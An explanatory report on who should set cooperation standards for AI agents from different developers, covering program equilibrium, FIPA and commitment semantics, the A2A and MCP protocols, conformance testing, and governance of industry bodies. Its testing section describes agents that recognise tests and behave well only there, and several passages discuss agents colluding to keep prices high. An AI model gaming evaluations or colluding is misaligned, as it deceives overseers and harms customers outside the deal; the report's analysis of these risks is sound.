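# Who should set the standards for cooperation between AI agents from different developers?

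## Why would agents from different developers need a shared standard for cooperating?

AI agents built by different companies have begun to shop, bargain and hand work to one another, and no organisation has settled authority over the rules for these encounters. *When Agents Meet* (Venkit, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple case in which a buyer asks a personal AI assistant for a reliable sedan under $35,000, and the assistant talks to the sales agents of three dealerships. If one company built the assistant and another built the sales agents, the two sides may not agree on whether a quoted price is a firm offer, whether a dealership's agent can pass on what it learns about the buyer's budget, or what happens if one side backs out after the other has turned down a rival offer.

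Parts of this scene already exist. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) describes agents that negotiate supplier contracts and close deals. Colville's *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (2026) reports that several rival companies sell personal agents to the public. Wilson's *Your next customer may be an AI agent. Is your business ready?* (2026) reports that OpenAI added a wallet to ChatGPT in November 2026 so that agents can help people choose and pay for products. Rules of conduct are less advanced. Loupia's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* (2026) reports that Anthropic is asking law firms how they defend a client without crushing the other side before it sends its own agents out to negotiate.

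An AI agent here is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools and dealing with people or other agents. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for, so the car buyer is one agent's principal and the dealership is the other's. A cooperation standard is a shared specification that lets agents from different developers reach and keep mutually beneficial arrangements. Some standards are formally approved, while others, called de facto standards, become standard because enough developers adopt them.

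Two specifications that spread by adoption already meet part of this need. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to connect agents to tools and data. Without a common format, every pairing of an agent and a tool may need its own connecting code, so 50 agents and 200 tools could require 10,000 connectors. With a common format, each agent and each tool needs only one connector, or 250 in all. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) puts the number of supported tools above 170,000. Google's Agent2Agent (A2A), released in April 2025, connects agents to other agents. An agent publishes an "Agent Card" that describes what it can do. Another agent finds the card, sends a task, receives updates while the work runs and collects the result. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that neither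 agent has to reveal its plans, tools or prompts. Rival AI companies are working together on further protocols, according to PYMNTS's *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (2026).

The car buyer's assistant could use A2A to find the dealership's agent and ask for a price, but A2A does not cover whether the dealership honours that price.

### Programs that read each other's code

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each principal gets 3. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, its principal gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent gets more for its principal by defecting, whatever the other agent does (5 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0). Two agents that serve their principals faithfully therefore both defect, and each principal gets 1 instead of the 3 they would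 have got if both had cooperated.

Training agents to be generous is a doubtful way to get them to cooperate. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) point out that an agent negotiating a contract should not compromise when it could get its principal a better deal.

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) describes another way to make cooperation stable. Each player submits a program instead of a move, and each program can read the other's text before choosing. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by changing only their own program. Tennenholtz's example is a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. When both players submit it, both earn 3. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who switched earns at most 1. Cooperation is therefore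 stable even in a game played only once, with no court and no reputation to protect.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls this program CliqueBot, because it cooperates only with the clique of its own copies. The copies must match exactly, and *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that even a stray comment in one of them stops them from cooperating. Barasz and colleagues studied a more flexible program, FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects if it does not.

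Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each waits on a proof about the other, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. By this theorem, a formal system that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself. Let the statement be "both FairBots cooperate". If a proof of it existed, each FairBot would find it and, following its code, cooperate, so the statement would be true. This reasoning is provable from the two programs' code, so by Löb's theorem a proof of the statement exists. Both FairBots find it and cooperate, even if they are written in different programming languages.

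Now let one company ship CliqueBot and another ship FairBot. CliqueBot compares the two texts, finds a difference and defects. FairBot looks for a proof that CliqueBot will cooperate. No such proof exists, because CliqueBot is going to defect, so FairBot defects too. Each program does well with its own kind, and together they earn 1 each:

| | Firm 2 ships CliqueBot | Firm 2 ships FairBot |
|---|---|---|
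| **Firm 1 ships CliqueBot** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **Firm 1 ships FairBot** | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

Either firm could fix the mismatch by switching to the other's program, but if both switch at once, their programs will again be mismatched. They need an announcement that both hear, and neither has any reason to care which program the announcer picks.

Better design reduces the problem. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, examined four programs, including FairBot, that researchers had built on quite different principles. CliqueBot fails to cooperate with any of them. The four cooperate with one another, except for one pair whose cooperation depends on a setting. One of that pair, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent would defect, with at least some chosen probability, against a program that always defects. The other cooperates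 unconditionally a small fraction of the time, and otherwise runs its opponent's code and copies the result. If that fraction is 5%, it defects against such a program 95% of the time, so a PrudentBot that requires 99% defects and cooperation breaks down. Even with programs designed to be flexible, somebody has to make sure these two numbers are compatible.

### When each side prefers a different standard

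When agents can read each other's code, many agreements also become stable, including unequal ones. Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can support any achievable outcome in which each player gets at least what it could guarantee itself against an opponent trying to minimize its payoff. With the payoffs above, that minimum is 1. If one agent always cooperates while the other defects half the time, their principals average 1.5 and 4 respectively. Both averages exceed the minimum, so some pair of programs makes this arrangement an equilibrium.

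The parties therefore have to choose among workable arrangements, and they may well disagree. Suppose two firms can each adopt standard A or standard B. If both adopt A, Firm 1 gets 4 and Firm 2 gets 2. If both adopt B, Firm 1 gets 2 and Firm 2 gets 4. If they fail to agree, each gets 1. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) lists this situation, in which several reasonable solutions are incompatible, among the causes of conflict between agents.

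Left to themselves, the firms can do badly. If each holds out for its favourite, both get 1. The game also has an equilibrium in which each firm picks at random, choosing its own favourite three times in four. They then match only three times in eight and average 1.75 each, which is less than the 2 that either would get by accepting the other's favourite.

A setter whom both firms follow removes that loss, but it matters who the setter is. If the setter tosses a fair coin between A and B, each firm gets 3 on average. If Firm 1 controls the setter, the setter picks A every time and Firm 2 gets 2. Firm 2 will still comply, because it would get only 1 if it didn't. Wide adoption of a standard is therefore good evidence that firms prefer it to having none, but poor evidence that it is fair.

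Capable agents with the same goal can mostly settle terms by talking, without a standing rule. Hammond and colleagues note that one such agent can announce its plan and the rest can follow, since nobody gains by lying. With A and B, though, each side gains by pretending that it can only use its own standard. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent can easily promise to cooperate, but it gets 5 instead of 3 by breaking that promise. Repeated dealings help, since a cheated agent can retaliate next time, but they also allow many stable patterns, and the agents still have to settle on the same one.

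### How far real agents are from these games

Today's AI agents are quite far from Tennenholtz's assumption that agents can read each other's code. A language model's behaviour comes from a huge number of numerical weights rather than a few readable lines, and companies seldom give competitors the weights of their best models. A2A is built on the opposite assumption, that agents will keep their internals private. In 2025 Hammond and colleagues still described many of the results on mutual transparency as "very much theoretical in nature".

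In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) studied an intermediate case, in which programs do not see the opponent's code but receive a belief about it. That belief might come from test queries or from knowing which model family the opponent belongs to. Duclaux and colleagues proved that if each side can change what its agent does without changing what the other side observes, the program game has exactly the same outcomes as the ordinary game, at least where players do not randomise. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players then defect and receive a payoff of 1 each.

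An agent can behave well on every test input and still defect on inputs outside the test set, so a test deters cheating only if the agent cannot tell it apart from a real encounter. Partial transparency is still useful. In simulations of the Prisoner's Dilemma, Duclaux and colleagues found that more transparency led to more cooperation.

A halfway option is for language models to write short programs that make the moves for them. To test whether models could read such programs, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner showed each model the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten straight rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84% after the researchers scrambled every name in the code. Models have improved a lot since then and would presumably score higher.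 A more serious limit is that a program governs only the moves made through it, so a dealership's agent could submit an honest bidding program and still misdescribe the car.

For now, most of the assurance that agents could in theory get from reading each other's code must come from outside the agents, through audits, records and penalties that somebody has to design and run.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

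Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of multi-agent systems by the agents' objectives and by whether the agents should cooperate. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same objective fail to align their behaviour. Conflict, which they define broadly, occurs when agents with different but overlapping objectives reach an outcome that could be better for one of them without being worse for the others. Collusion occurs when agents cooperate but should be competing.

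To demonstrate miscoordination, Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which cars pull right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the special training. GPT-3.5 is an old model, but the failures came from conflicting conventions, so much stronger models would probably fail too if they had no time to confer. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as AI systems get better at communicating. They do not expect the same of conflict or collusion, which may get worse as systems become more capable because the agents' incentives cause those problems.

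Collusion complicates the case for cooperation standards. Hammond and colleagues describe a study in which margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors after German petrol stations adopted adaptive pricing software in 2017. A mechanism that helps agents keep their promises will also help three dealerships' agents honor an agreement to keep the price of a sedan high. Whoever writes the standard has to decide which kinds of cooperation it should support, and that decision affects the car buyer, who is not a party to the deal.

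### The candidates and five tests

AI developers could write the rules together in a consortium, a group run by its members without a government mandate. Firms could bind one another by private contract, with damages or exclusion for those who break the terms. Open internet bodies such as the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains most of the internet's core protocols, could write the rules through a process that outsiders may join. Formal standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) could adopt standards under their set procedures. National and European regulators could write requirements into law or give legal weight to a standard drafted by others. States could agree on rules by treaty.

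Five tests help in choosing among them: legitimacy, speed, capture risk, geopolitical reach and power to secure compliance.

An authority is legitimate if the people its rules affect have good reason to accept its right to make them. We can judge this by looking at who may vote, comment and appeal, and whether the authority publishes its reasons. Cases where a weak party's objection changed a draft are even better evidence. Adoption figures are weak evidence, because Firm 2 adopts standard A even when Firm 1 has rigged the choice.

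A standards body's speed can be measured by how long it takes to turn a proposal into a specification that developers can use, and to fix a flaw once it is discovered. Agent protocols can spread quickly. Bucknall and colleagues cite a count of more than 70,000 potential MCP servers, the small programs that offer tools to agents, about 15 months after MCP's launch. The internet took roughly two decades to reach a similar number of hosts. A body that needs three years per standard will probably end up approving whichever protocol developers have already adopted.

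A rule-making process is captured when some of the parties it should bind control it to their own advantage. Evidence for judging this includes who pays for the process, who chairs and edits, and whether decisions ever go against the largest member. A single choice of standard A doesn't prove capture, but ten in a row should raise suspicion, since a fair coin lands heads ten times in a row less than once in a thousand tries.

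A standard's geopolitical reach is the range of countries, including rivals, whose developers follow it. Membership lists tend to overstate this reach. The evidence is stronger when American, Chinese and European companies build working products to the same specification, or when a government accepts that specification in its purchasing or law.

Power to secure compliance matters most where a developer can gain by breaking a rule. Once both firms have adopted A, neither gains by being the only one to abandon it. Message formats are much like this, because each developer finds a format more useful as others adopt it. Bucknall and colleagues attribute the success of agent protocols to such network effects and to soft power, without any mandate. Promises about conduct are closer to the Prisoner's Dilemma, where an agent that cheats a cooperator gains 2 for its principal. A penalty deters cheating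 only if its size, multiplied by the chance of detection, exceeds 2, so if an inspector catches one violation in four, the penalty must be above 8. Evidence that a body can secure compliance would include records of violations found, certificates refused, fines collected or members expelled, and of firms that changed their conduct afterwards.

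## Can a standard fix how agents behave, or only how they exchange messages?

Suppose a shop's agent asks a courier company's agent to deliver a box by Friday, and the courier's agent replies "agree". A standard could settle three separate things about this exchange.

Suppose a shop's agent asks a courier's agent to deliver a box by Friday, and the courier's agent replies "agree". An interoperability format is a rule about how the messages are written: where "agree" goes, how the reply refers to the request, and how the agents write the address and date. It leaves open what either agent does afterwards. The meaning of "agree" determines whether the courier plans to deliver by Friday or owes the shop a delivery by then. The courier's behaviour is whether it then delivers the box, warns the shop in time and covers the loss, or does neither. A behavioural commitment is a rule or promise about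 what an agent will do in stated circumstances.

The shop's agent can receive a correctly formatted reply and interpret it as the courier's agent intended, and the delivery may still not arrive on Friday. MCP and A2A deal almost entirely with format. In the late 1990s, a group of companies and universities also tried to standardise meaning, but ran into a problem that still limits what agent standards can do.

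### How FIPA defined "agree"

By its own account, the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA) began in Switzerland in 1996 to write standards for agents from different makers. These agents were hand-written programs, not language models. Many used KQML, a message language that came from a US military research programme and had split into dialects that other projects could not read. FIPA wrote its own language, and FIPA (1997) reported early changes meant to help KQML agents switch to it.

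FIPA (2002) set out 22 types of message, including "request", "propose", "agree" and "refuse", each with a formal definition. Its example for "agree" happens to be a box delivery. If agent *i* agrees with agent *j* to do *a* once condition φ holds, the definition is, slightly simplified:

agree(*i*, *j*, *a*, φ) = inform(*i*, *j*, "*i* intends to do *a* once φ holds")

Agent *i* may send this message only if it believes the statement about itself and does not believe that *j* already has a view on it. "Accept-proposal", which closes a negotiation, has the same definition except that *j* performs the action.

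Under this definition, "agree" only reports what an agent intended when it sent the message. A courier's agent that sincerely agrees on Monday and changes its mind on Tuesday has therefore complied with the standard. One that never intended to deliver has broken it, but nobody outside the courier company can show that. FIPA was fairly open about how little its messages guaranteed, explaining in its notes on "cancel" that an agent may ignore a request to stop an action.

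Wooldridge (1998), in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, formalized the difficulty by asking whether an independent observer could determine if a program respects the official meaning of the messages it sends. Checking grammar is easy, but when meaning is defined in terms of beliefs and intentions, the observer must work out what the program believes and intends, and most programs contain nothing identifiable as an intention.

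Munindar Singh, a computer scientist at North Carolina State University, made much the same objection in 1998. Agents from different makers are built differently, so there is no uniform way to determine what they believe. He added that definitions like FIPA's assume speakers are sincere, which makes them a poor fit for commerce, where a seller may have good reason to bluff.

FIPA's approach is defensible when one company runs all the agents, because its engineers can build them to be sincere and use the definitions to determine how an agent should react to each message. The objection applies when the shop and the courier use agents from different developers, which is the case that matters here. It is probably stronger for language models than for the programs of 1998, because a model can write "I intend to deliver" without that sentence describing whatever will determine its next action,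 and its developer is unlikely to let a competitor inspect it.

On 8 June 2005, FIPA became a standards committee of the IEEE, an engineers' association that publishes technical standards. Seven years later, in *FIPA wants you!*, Huget (2012) was still looking for volunteers to turn FIPA's specifications into IEEE standards. Joining the IEEE placed FIPA within a recognised organisation, but it did not provide people to do this work or make agents' intentions observable. Moreira, Wooldridge and Bordini (2011) still described it as extremely difficult to give a satisfactory account of meaning for agent communication languages.

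### Commitments that outsiders can check

Singh proposed defining a message by the public commitment it creates. When the courier's agent sends "agree", the courier owes the shop a delivery, whatever the agent's internal state. Similarly, a bidder at an auction owes the price even if he raised his hand by mistake.

Such a commitment has four parts: who owes, to whom, on what condition, and what. Here the courier owes the shop delivery by Friday, provided that the shop hands over the box by Wednesday. An observer can then follow what becomes of it:

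| What happens | Status of the commitment |
|---|---|
| The shop does not hand over the box by Wednesday | Lapsed |
| The shop tells the courier not to bother | Released |
| The shop hands over the box and it arrives by Friday | Kept |
| The shop hands over the box and Friday passes without a delivery | Broken |

Singh wrote his version in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what is true at which time, so "delivered by Friday" is either true or false once Friday is over. To check this, an observer needs the messages and some proof of the handover and the delivery, but not the agents' code, so both developers can keep their trade secrets.

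This improves on FIPA's definitions, but it works much better for some promises than for others. To check a promise to deliver a box, somebody has to record that the box reached the door, and both sides have to trust the record. If the courier's agent also promises not to pass on the shop's customer list, a breach may leave no trace. A promise to bargain in good faith is even harder to check, because two honest observers could read the same messages and disagree about whether it was kept.

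A commitment of this kind also gives the courier no reason to keep it. As in the Prisoner's Dilemma, defining cheating clearly does not reduce what the courier gains by it.

### What today's protocols contain

Kang and Diponegoro (2026), in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, examined five protocols for rules that go beyond message exchange. They listed six things a group of agents would need to make decisions together: membership, structured debate, voting, a record of dissent, a way to refer decisions to a human, and an audit trail. They read each specification as it stood in June 2026 and gave the protocol 2 points for each item it fully provided, 1 for each it partly provided and 0 for each it lacked, for a maximum of 12.

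| Protocol | Main purpose | Partial marks for | Score out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | Connecting agents to tools and data | Audit trail | 1 |
| A2A | Delegating tasks | Membership | 1 |
| ACP (Agent Communication Protocol) | Structured conversation, including offers and counter-offers | Membership, debate | 2 |
| ANP (Agent Network Protocol) | Routing messages between agents | None | 0 |
| ERC-8004 | Registries of identity and trust on the Ethereum blockchain | Membership, audit trail | 2 |

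No protocol fully provided any of the six, and none had anything for voting, dissent or referral to a human. The exact scores deserve less weight than this pattern. Kang and Diponegoro acknowledge that "partial" took judgement and that their list comes from Western theories of organisation, such as parliamentary procedure. They counted only what a specification contains, not what developers might build on top of it. MCP got its single point partly for sessions, which kept track of a connection between messages, but it dropped them the following month.

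The study also measured group decision-making, which the shop and the courier don't need, rather than the keeping of commitments. Because Kang and Diponegoro deliberately left payment and incentives out of their list, a courier using a protocol that scored 12 could still leave the box in the depot on Friday. Excellent rules on broken promises could, in principle, exist in a protocol that scored 0. Finding out whether A2A and MCP have such rules requires reading their specifications.

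The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* contains many firm requirements. An agent must send updates in the order they occurred, reject requests that lack valid credentials, and return a specified error when it does not support the requested version. It must also comply with data protection law. This last requirement does concern how agents behave, but legislators decide what the law requires and regulators enforce it.

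A2A represents the delivery as a task with a status. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry group for agent protocols, counts nine possible states in version 1.0, including "submitted", "working", "completed" and "rejected". Google Cloud's *REST Resource* defines "submitted" to mean that the task has arrived and the agent has acknowledged it. The courier's agent therefore has a standard way to reject the job but no standard way to promise to do it. It can write "we guarantee Friday" in the text of a message, but A2A attaches no consequence to those words. The courier's agent also sets the status, so "completed" means only that the courier's side has reported the job as done.

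Even the wording of the promise may be lost. Under the A2A Protocol, the agent doing the work decides which messages to keep in the task's history, and the other side may not rely on finding them there unless the two have separately agreed on this. A shop that wants evidence for a dispute therefore needs to keep its own copy.

MCP comes closer to rules of conduct in one place. Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025) includes the principles that an application must get a user's explicit consent before using any tool and must not send the user's data elsewhere without permission. But "must" is in lower case there, and the specification gives such words their binding sense only in capitals. It also acknowledges that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level" and advises developers to build good consent procedures themselves. The Model Context Protocol draft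 from July 2026 includes the same acknowledgment.

The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) added no rules about what an agent does with a tool once connected. The list of changes covers connections, login credentials, error codes, caching and a twelve-month notice period before the project removes a feature (Model Context Protocol, 2026). SecurityWeek reported an assessment by the internet company Akamai that the revision leaves developers and operators to make security decisions that the protocol used to enforce.

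Developers can write extensions to A2A, and an agent can make an extension compulsory and reject any client that does not support it. Someone could write a "commitment" extension with Singh's four parts and a deadline. Kang and Diponegoro found that by June 2026 nobody had proposed an extension for any of their six items, though they thought the gap could narrow considerably within six to twelve months. They point out that ERC-8004 added reputation scores about six months after researchers noted their absence. A commitment extension would define what "agree" means, but a courier could support it fully and still deliver late.

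### Testing a format and testing conduct

A developer can use a fixed list of test cases to check whether software follows a message format. For example, a tester can send a request with an unsupported version number and check whether the program returns the right error. Quarkus' *A2A Java SDK 1.0.0.Final Released* describes a test kit that runs set scenarios to check whether A2A software in different programming languages works together. Model Context Protocol (2026) reports that its official toolkit for the Ruby programming language passed 100% of the conformance tests for two versions of MCP. A fixed list can miss a bug, but developers will usually notice it soon because two agents will fail to connect.

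Testers can't list every situation in which an agent might break a promise. Whether a courier's agent honours a deal may depend on the price of fuel, a better offer from another shop, or the wording of a message. These factors can combine in too many ways to test them all, so testers have to check a sample.

If an agent breaks a fraction *p* of its promises, the chance that it keeps all of them in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An agent that fails 1% of the time would get through 300 trials without a failure about 4.9% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰), and an agent that fails more often would do so even less. A tester who sees no failures in 300 trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below about 1%. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so showing that the rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

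Whether 1% is good enough depends on the stakes. A courier's agent that makes 100,000 promises a day could pass this test and still break nearly 1,000 of them.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real dealings. If the tester rewords each of 30 situations ten times and the agent reacts the same way to every rewording, there are only 30 independent trials, and the limit rises from 1% to about 9.5%. A new version of the model may behave differently, so an old result is weak evidence about it. A hostile agent can also search for the rare message that makes the courier's agent give way, in which case the average failure rate is the wrong measure.

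The calculation does not hold if the agent can tell that it is being tested. An agent that breaks one promise in five with real customers, but recognises 99% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, would fail only 0.2% of trials and have a 55% chance of passing all 300. If it recognises every test, it will pass however many trials are run.

Better test results can mislead for the same reason. Suppose a new version of the courier's agent breaks fewer promises in tests than the old one did, but also remarks more often that it is in a test. Some of the improvement may come from better conduct and some from the agent recognizing the test, and inspectors can't separate the two using the failure rate alone. They can sample real deliveries instead, but only if somebody has kept reliable records.

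### Agent IDs, logs and attested code

An agent ID ties an agent to the company or person behind it. According to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms*, A2A 1.0 introduced signed Agent Cards, which let another agent check cryptographically who issued the card. Signing is optional. pkg.go.dev's *a2a* (2026), the documentation for A2A's code in the Go programming language, describes the card as a "self-describing manifest". A signature proves who made the claims on the card, but not that they are true, so a courier with a validly signed card can still advertise next-day delivery and take a week.

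An ID is useful mainly because it lets people remember and complain. The shop can avoid a courier that let it down, give it a bad rating, or sue it. This works only if the courier can't escape its record by registering a new agent under a new name. The ID therefore has to lead back to a company that would lose a lot by starting again.

A tamper-evident log preserves what the agents told each other. Each entry includes a short fingerprint of the entry before it, so changing an old entry makes the later fingerprints stop matching. If the courier holds the only copy, it can rebuild the whole chain, so the shop or a third party needs to hold at least the latest fingerprint. Of the five protocols that Kang and Diponegoro studied, only ERC-8004 came with such records, which it got from its underlying blockchain. They judged writing to a blockchain too slow and expensive for live discussion among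 many agents, though one entry per completed deal seems more manageable. A log can prove that the courier's agent agreed to Friday, but not that the box arrived, because the delivery notice it records may be false.

Attestation provides evidence of which software is running. A protected area of a chip can sign a statement identifying the program loaded into it. ERC-8004 has a registry for such evidence and for two alternatives: mathematical proofs that a particular model produced a particular output, and checks by validators who rerun the work and lose a deposit if they cheat. For the courier, attestation closes one gap in testing by letting the shop confirm that the agent it deals with is the version that passed the 300 trials. But it adds no information about how that version behaves, for example when it gets a better offer.

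Attestation is more useful for a short program that people can read. The shop and the courier could hand the payment to a small attested program that releases it when the customer's phone confirms delivery, and refunds it on Saturday otherwise. That program can bind behaviour, much as Tennenholtz's programs do, but it controls only the money it holds, so it can't make the courier deliver. It also depends on an accurate signal from the customer's phone.

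Together, the three tools can establish who made a promise, what it was and which software made it. Somebody still has to judge whether the courier broke the promise and, if so, impose a penalty.

### The authority that each task needs

A message format needs little enforcement, because a developer who gets it wrong finds out when the connection fails. A consortium, an open internet body or even a single company can write a workable format and publish tests for it. The main risks are that one firm shapes the format to suit its own products and that rival formats split the market.

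Setting the meaning of "agree" is more contentious, because it decides who bears the loss when something goes wrong. Couriers would like it to mean a promise to try to deliver, while shops would like it to mean an obligation to deliver. As in the choice between standards A and B, whoever writes the definition can favour one side without driving the other away. The definition therefore needs a process in which both sides of the trade can vote and outsiders can object, and it needs courts that will accept it in a dispute. A single definition seems unlikely to work for every trade, since a late parcel and a late share sale cause very different losses.

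Enforcing a standard for how agents behave requires an authority that can demand records, inspect without warning and impose penalties. Kang and Diponegoro cite some evidence that outside rules can change what agents do. In an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, public rules for language-model agents cut collusion from 50% to 5.6%. Outside experiments, inspection is usually patchy, so the penalty for each detected breach has to be large. Trading partners can write penalties into a contract, and a regulator can fine a company that never signed one. A standards body can specify the tests, logs and IDs that such an authority would rely on, but it usually has no power to fine anyone, and some standards bodies don't want to enforce behaviour. For example, one proposal for agent work at the IETF leaves the behavioural security of agents out of its scope.

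## Could the leading AI developers set the rules themselves?

The companies that build the leading AI models already belong to two groups that could write rules for how agents interact. The Frontier Model Forum works on the safety of the most advanced models. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) maintains the MCP and A2A protocols.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to promote safety research and develop best practices, according to Campus Technology's *Tech Companies Announce Frontier Model Forum to Address Safe, Responsible AI Development* (2023). They planned for an executive board to lead it. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 the member firms signed an agreement to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. The agreement may help one company learn of an attack that another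 has already seen, but it doesn't cover how the companies' agents treat each other.

The Forum has said little about agents that interact. In early 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked for advice on agent security. The Forum's reply, Frontier Model Forum (2026), listed multi-agent interaction among five areas where it wanted the government to fund research and develop guidance. The reply gave the subject one sentence, saying that it brings new risks as well as opportunities for defenders.

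Frontier Model Forum's issue brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (June 2026) goes further but deals mainly with attacks on agents. One safeguard it describes for riskier uses is never to let an agent combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. The car buyer's assistant needs all three, because it knows the buyer's budget, reads the dealers' messages and answers them. The safeguard makes sense against hackers, but an agent that followed it strictly could hardly bargain. The Forum also acknowledges that people can't realistically review every output when many agents work in parallel, but leaves open how to oversee them.

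The Forum does not appear to have issued any binding norms for its members' agents. Both documents offer advice that members have not promised to follow.

Three of the founders want a stronger body. OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that it was working on one with Anthropic and Google (*OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, The Straits Times, 2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes plans for it to set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying auditors. The companies modelled their plan on FINRA, which regulates US brokerage firms. But FINRA can end a broker's business by expelling it, because US law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join, and a federal agency supervises FINRA. The AI companies wanted federal oversight too, but that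 plan stalled for lack of support inside the Trump administration. Nobody has yet set out what the new body could do to a company that broke its rules, and none of its reported tasks concerns bargains between agents.

### Who decides at the Agentic AI Foundation

The AAIF is much closer to the daily business of agents. It opened in December 2025 as a fund within the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, and Agentic AI Foundation (2026) counted 305 members in October 2026. Members pay fees according to their tier, and the tier determines how much say they have. Bucknall and colleagues compared seats on its governing board with those at two other Linux Foundation groups:

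| Tier | AAIF | Cloud Native Computing Foundation | PyTorch Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platinum | One seat each | One seat each | One seat each |
| Gold | One seat in total | One per five members, up to three | One per three members |
| Silver | None | One per ten members, up to three | One per ten members, up to three |
| Others | None | Four | Two |

The AAIF's eight platinum members are Amazon's cloud business AWS, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They make up less than 3% of the membership but hold eight of the nine board seats. The charter caps the tier at eight, so a ninth company can't buy a platinum membership. The board controls the budget and reviews which projects may join. A separate technical committee oversees the foundation's technical vision, and only platinum members may appoint people to it. Anthropic, Block and OpenAI contributed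 the founding projects, so for the first three years each of them can veto charter changes, new policies, new projects and an increase in the platinum cap.

The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) decide what goes into it. Under its published rules, six core maintainers steer the specification, and two lead maintainers can veto any decision. These positions belong to individuals, not to their employers. The core maintainers can nominate a new one by majority, subject to the leads' approval, and the leads can remove core maintainers. Leads serve for life, and if one leaves, the other picks the successor.

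Nobody can make this leadership more accountable without its two leads, because only a lead may propose an amendment to the governance rules. Bucknall and colleagues write that only these two people can decide to do so, but two-thirds of the core maintainers and a Linux Foundation company must then approve the amendment. This is a fairly weak check, since the leads appoint and remove core maintainers.

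Accounts of A2A's "donation" can refer to either of two events. Google gave the protocol to the Linux Foundation, which launched it as a project on 23 June 2025 (Linux Foundation, 2025). It moved into the AAIF only on 17 August 2026 (Agentic AI Foundation, *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack*, 2026). The founding companies of the Linux Foundation project were AWS, Cisco, Google, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow. IBM merged its rival protocol into A2A in August 2025 and joined those seven on the project's steering committee. A2A therefore began with seats for companies, while MCP's seats go to individuals. However, Bucknall and colleagues found that every MCP leader works for one of the AAIF's eight platinum members.

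### How MCP handled long-running tasks

Anyone may propose a change to MCP, but the proposal needs a sponsor among the maintainers before it goes through draft, review and implementation. Proposal 2663 concerned Tasks, a feature that lets an agent start a long job and check later whether it has finished. Tasks had been part of the core specification. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* explains that it could become an optional extension with its own version number with the release of 28 July 2026, so developers who don't need it can leave it out.

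A week later the Agents Working Group, which looked after Tasks, adopted a charter. Model Context Protocol's *Agents Charter* made the group responsible for collecting developer feedback, fixing ambiguities and getting Tasks back into the core. Additions to the specification needed consensus in the group, then approval from the core maintainers. The group's two leads came from AWS and Microsoft. The Microsoft lead, Caitie McCaffrey, is also a core maintainer, so she could take part at both stages. That probably speeds up approval, but it makes the second stage less independent.

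The project turned this working group into an interest group on 16 October 2026, according to *I Mapped Every MCP Working Group, Interest Group, And Extension* (Lane, 2026). In MCP, working groups write proposals, while interest groups discuss problems, and their input on proposed changes is welcome but not required.

Part of this apparent retreat from rules for agents was a reorganization. Tasks went to another working group, and the interest group is still expected to recommend whether Model Context Protocol (MCP) needs an extension for agents. A2A had also joined the AAIF two months earlier, so a second agent-to-agent protocol there was less useful.

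The August charter is better evidence of low interest. It listed no members besides the two leads, and nobody had yet taken charge of evaluating an agents extension. That extension was meant to help agents find one another, delegate work and hold longer exchanges, so even it would not have made the courier's agent keep its commitment.

### The argument over concentrated power

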